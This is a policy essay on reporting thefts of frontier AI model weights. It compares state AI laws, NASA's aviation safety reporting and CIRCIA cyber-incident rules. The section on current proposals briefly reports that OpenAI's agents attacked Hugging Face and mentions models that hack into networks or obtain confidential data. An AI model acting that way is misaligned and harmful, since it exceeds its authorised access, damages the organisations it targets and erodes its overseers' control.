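The case for strict secrecy is that developers will write fuller reports if very few people can read them. A company that trusts the receiving office might admit that it forgot to patch a server, or that it still doesn't know how the intruder got in. Much of the useful detail in a state report will be voluntary. But secrecy doesn't help if the company mainly fears the person reading the report, as it may in Illinois, where the Attorney General receives a copy.

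Another option is to send every weight-breach report automatically to law enforcement and intelligence agencies. Investigators would not have to wait for an emergency manager or financial regulator to decide whom to call. Weight breaches should also be rare enough for the FBI to read every report. The strongest objection is that automatic forwarding could make developers more guarded about what they report. A company with many foreign customers may not want American intelligence agencies to have a description of its defenses, and each agency that keeps a copy is another target for thieves. Intelligence agencies may also classify what they learn, which would make it harder to warn others.

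Prompt, anonymous warnings to other developers would address that last problem. A useful warning can be short: the addresses of the servers the intruder used, a way to recognize the malicious software, and the flaw that let the intruder in. It doesn't have to mention the victim, the model or whether the theft succeeded. There are so few frontier developers that the recipients may guess the victim anyway, but the risk there is mostly embarrassment, which is much less serious than the theft of a second model. If the warning leaks, the intruder will also learn which servers to abandon. Investigators could ask for a delay of a few days to deal with that risk.

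Finally, the public could learn of a breach once the developer has contained it. Customers could then judge whether to trust the company, and voters could judge whether officials had acted. But nobody can contain a stolen copy of the weights, so a disclosure law would need a clearer trigger than containment, such as the end of the repairs or a fixed number of days. In 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission chose a fixed period, requiring listed companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it was material to investors. The rule allowed the US Attorney General to delay disclosure on national security grounds.

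### Aviation reports to NASA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Investigators found that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

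The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and pilots, started a reporting program in May 1975. Less than a year later, it had NASA, which can't fine pilots or suspend their licenses, take over the reports. The FAA did this because it recognized that its own "regulatory and enforcement roles" would discourage people from trusting the program, as quoted in AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*.

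NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) handles a report. Two analysts read it within five working days, and one may phone the reporter to clarify details. Analysts then remove everything that could identify the reporter and send the reporter the section with their name as proof of filing. NASA destroys the original reports and puts selected anonymous versions in a public database. If a report describes an urgent hazard, NASA sends an anonymous alert to an organization that can fix it.

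By April 2026, NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts. It generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, though in February 2026 it received 8,846 and issued 36 alerts.

Pilots and other aviation workers also have a personal reason to report. The FAA can still find that a reporter broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend their certificate if:

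- the violation was accidental;
- it didn't involve a crime, an accident, or evidence that the person was unqualified or incompetent;
- the FAA hasn't found the person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

A separate law, 49 U.S.C. 44735, forbids the FAA to release to the public certain safety information that people and airlines provide voluntarily, such as reports from airlines' employee programs and recorded flight data. The ban doesn't apply once the FAA has removed anything likely to identify who submitted the information. The ban is stronger than most of the state exemptions for AI incident reports, which don't clearly forbid release.

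Section 44735 binds the FAA but not NASA. NASA protects reporters' identities under the Freedom of Information Act's exemptions for internal deliberations and personal privacy, according to the *Supporting Statement* it filed with the White House budget office in 2025. An AI developer couldn't use the privacy exemption, because the Supreme Court held in 2011 that corporations have no "personal privacy" under the act.

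### What aviation suggests about the four positions

Aviation only partly supports the case for strict secrecy. NASA hides who reported an event but publishes much of what happened. The system also offers a waiver of penalties, and reports go to NASA rather than the regulator, so nobody can tell from the number of reports whether secrecy, the waiver or the separate recipient persuades people to report.

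In its filing, NASA predicts "a significant loss of safety data" if reporters lose their protections. That is plausible, but the forecast comes from the agency that runs the program. Reports grew from about 400 a month in the early days to 8,841 a month in 2023, but much of that growth may come from easier filing rather than greater trust. NASA estimated in 2025 that airlines would forward about 107,100 of roughly 126,000 aviation reports a year, or 85%. The FAA acknowledges that many incidents still go unreported and that some people file mainly to reduce their blame.

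The near miss before the TWA crash is a good argument for anonymous warnings, since a competitor's pilots needed the information and didn't get it. But a warning about a mountain stays accurate after it is published, while an intruder who hears about a warning can switch servers. A public database would therefore be a poor way to warn AI developers, and a private message to a few security teams would be safer.

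Removing names also works much better in aviation, because a pilot who misreads a chart is one of many thousands, while a frontier developer might be one of six. Reports to NASA come from individuals rather than businesses, so the closer equivalent in AI would be an engineer who reports a security failure without telling their employer, which the state laws treat as a whistleblower report.

Even aviation doesn't keep reports of crimes confidential. The FAA has NASA refer them to the Justice Department with the names left in. Stealing a model's weights is a crime, so under aviation's rules a report of the theft would go to federal investigators. Because the investigators would need the original report and the logs, the receiving office couldn't destroy its copy the way NASA does.

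Aviation also treats accidents differently from near misses. NASA's system excludes accidents. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates those and publishes reports that name the airline and the flight. The state AI laws, by contrast, require reports of weight breaches only when someone has been hurt, and they keep those reports from the public. If lawmakers copied aviation, they would collect confidential reports of thefts that hurt no one, and publish an account of those that did cause harm after an investigation.

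### Reports from critical infrastructure

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, or CIRCIA, is closer to what a weight-breach law would need because it deals with deliberate attacks on companies. It requires a covered company to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened. A "substantial loss of confidentiality" is enough, even if nobody is hurt, and copying the complete weights of a frontier model would very probably qualify.

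As the U.S. Code sets out, the report must include several things that the state AI forms leave out, as far as the company knows them:

- the flaws the intruder used and the defenses that were in place;
- the intruder's techniques;
- the kinds of information the intruder obtained;
- anything that identifies whoever the company believes was responsible.

The company must also preserve relevant data and update its report when it learns something important. CISA can issue a subpoena if it thinks a company has failed to report.

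CISA then has 24 hours to make the report available to other federal agencies that the President or the President's designee selects. The official who receives the report therefore doesn't decide whether to share it, whereas the state laws leave that decision to the recipient, which is their main weakness. CIRCIA also requires any federal agency that receives a cyber incident report to give it to CISA within 24 hours. If a developer told only the FBI, the report would still reach CISA, which is responsible for warning others.

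CISA must review each report immediately. If the incident is part of an ongoing threat, CISA must quickly send anonymized technical details and defensive advice to "appropriate stakeholders". These could reasonably include other AI developers, because another section of the U.S. Code lists technology providers among the groups with which CISA should improve information sharing.

### Limits on using a report against the company

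Under CIRCIA, federal agencies share reports widely with each other, but the law restricts how officials can use them. According to the U.S. Code's *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government*, agencies may use a report to find the source of a threat, prevent serious harm, or investigate and prosecute crimes arising from the incident. Federal, state and local governments may not use information obtained solely from the report to regulate or penalize the company. The FBI could therefore use a developer's report of a theft to pursue the thief, but California's Attorney General couldn't build an enforcement case against the developer on it.

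This protection doesn't apply if a government body expressly lets companies meet its own reporting rules by filing with CISA, which matters for the federal substitutes in the state AI laws. If California accepted a CISA report in place of a state report, its regulators could use the information in it. Regulators can also use the same facts if they learn them another way, for example from a whistleblower.

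The U.S. Code exempts CIRCIA reports from the Freedom of Information Act and state and local records laws. Filing a report doesn't waive the company's trade-secret protection, and nobody can use the report, or drafts written solely to prepare it, as evidence in court. People suing over an attack with a stolen model therefore couldn't obtain the developer's CIRCIA report, though they could still obtain its access logs and ordinary emails.

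These rules remove much of the reason for strict secrecy. A developer can be candid in its report because the people who read it are not allowed to punish the developer, and agencies that can trace the intruder still get the details. CIRCIA does not yet provide proof that this works, because its mandatory reporting has not begun.

### The final rule is not in force

The mandatory duties start only when CISA's final rule takes effect. Congress required CISA to finish the rule within 18 months of proposing it in April 2024, so it was due around October 2025. CISA sent the final version to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. It was still under review on 11 November, and its final provisions and effective date were unknown, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026).

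The rule will probably cover large AI developers. According to National Law Review, it applies to companies in 16 sectors unless they count as small businesses. Those sectors include information technology but not AI specifically, and a company with annual revenue above $500 million is unlikely to count as a small business.

Companies can already report to CISA voluntarily, and the agency introduced a more detailed form on 9 November. CIRCIA's delay applies only to the mandatory duties. On a plain reading, a developer that voluntarily reports a silent theft today gets the exemption from records requests and the limit on regulatory use, and CISA must make the report available to other agencies within 24 hours. These protections are much clearer than those the state AI laws offer for a below-threshold report. A developer should still have its lawyers confirm with CISA that the report qualifies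 before sending it.

In the earlier example of a theft in San Francisco, the developer confirms the theft on 1 March 2027. If the mandatory reporting rule were in force and covered the company, its report would be due by 4 March, and CISA would have to make it available to other agencies by 5 March. Under the state AI laws, the first reports would be due on 13 July, after a patient had died. With the rule, the FBI could therefore ask rental companies to preserve their server records more than four months earlier.

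### Where the comparison with CIRCIA fails

CISA estimated that its proposed reporting rule would cover about 316,000 organizations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). An anonymous warning about an attack on one of them reveals little about which one it was. But if the warning describes software that only frontier AI developers use, there may be only a few possible victims. CISA could leave out those details, but another developer might need them to find the intruder.

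CIRCIA's security standard may also be too low for these reports. CISA must protect them at least as well as a "moderate impact" federal system. Federal standards use that level when a breach would cause serious harm, and a higher level when the harm could be severe or catastrophic. A file that explains how to break into the networks of several frontier developers arguably belongs at the higher level. An intruder has already broken into one CISA system that held companies' security plans.

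CISA's 24-hour duty to share reports also depends on which agencies the President lists. If the President left out the NSA or the Commerce Department's AI testing center, CISA would have no duty under that section to give the omitted agency the report. CISA has no matching 24-hour duty to tell state offices, so California could learn of a theft late even if federal agencies responded quickly. CIRCIA does not require CISA to tell European regulators either.

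CIRCIA does more for oversight than the state AI laws, though it does not inform the public about each breach. Once the rule is in force, CISA must brief congressional leaders and two committees every month on the number of reports, the trends and the gaps in intelligence. Part of each briefing must be unclassified. A committee could notice a series of attacks on AI companies within weeks, while readers of the states' annual summaries might wait more than a year to learn of one.

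### Current proposals

The most recent major proposal, a Carnegie Endowment report of November 2026, advises California on how to implement SB 53. In its summary, Ziosi and colleagues call on the state to "ensure that sufficient information on serious incidents is reported to the government". They also expect many governments to want reports when a model causes serious harm within their borders.

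Those recommendations would change how much the government learns, but they don't name anyone new who could read the reports. If California decided that "sufficient information" included silent thefts, Cal OES would receive reports that nobody has to send today. If it required reports only after serious harm, the main gap in the current law would remain. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, both of which are subject to the law.

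In August 2026, a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 so that developers must watch for serious incidents while they train and test new models, for example a model that hacks into a network or gets hold of confidential data. The company also wanted stricter cybersecurity rules at every stage of development, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

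The request, as Quiroz-Gutierrez describes it, wouldn't give anyone new access to incident reports. Monitoring could help a company discover more incidents, but the results would stay inside the company unless the law also required reporting. The examples are also mostly about what models do rather than what outsiders do to them. The cybersecurity requirements are more relevant to breaches of model weights because they might prevent some thefts.

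Cost is a reasonable concern. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could protect OpenAI by raising smaller competitors' costs, though he thought the safeguards might also be necessary. A duty to forward reports would cost developers much less than constant monitoring, because the government would do most of the work.

In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues that the law has no systematic way to check companies' claims, no minimum safety standards, no easy way to update its rules and no plan for emergencies. ARI wants a federal agency to be able to change which incidents companies must report, and federal experts to have legal powers to respond to a catastrophic risk.

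This proposal would do more than the other two to get a report to someone who can act on it. A federal agency could remove the injury condition for weight breaches without waiting for Congress, and officials with emergency powers would need to see the reports. But the critique doesn't specify which agency would receive the reports or how quickly it would have to tell the FBI. ARI's point about updating the rules is also stronger for Congress than for California, whose legislature can change SB 53 more easily.

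The defense bill that the House passed in 2026 wouldn't guarantee that anyone saw a report, because it would extend a 2015 law that makes threat sharing voluntary. In 2024, Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis proposed a more open system, with a public database of voluntarily reported AI security incidents, including near misses, but Congress didn't pass their bill. Readers of such a database could often guess which developer was involved, as with the states' summaries.

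California could combine the best parts of the existing systems without waiting for Congress. It could require developers to report any confirmed copying of a frontier model's weights, and require Cal OES to tell the FBI and CISA within 24 hours. It could also bar its own regulators from using the report against the developer, but let them use evidence from other sources. Only Congress could similarly restrict federal regulators, so a developer would still have some reason to be careful about what it wrote in its reports.
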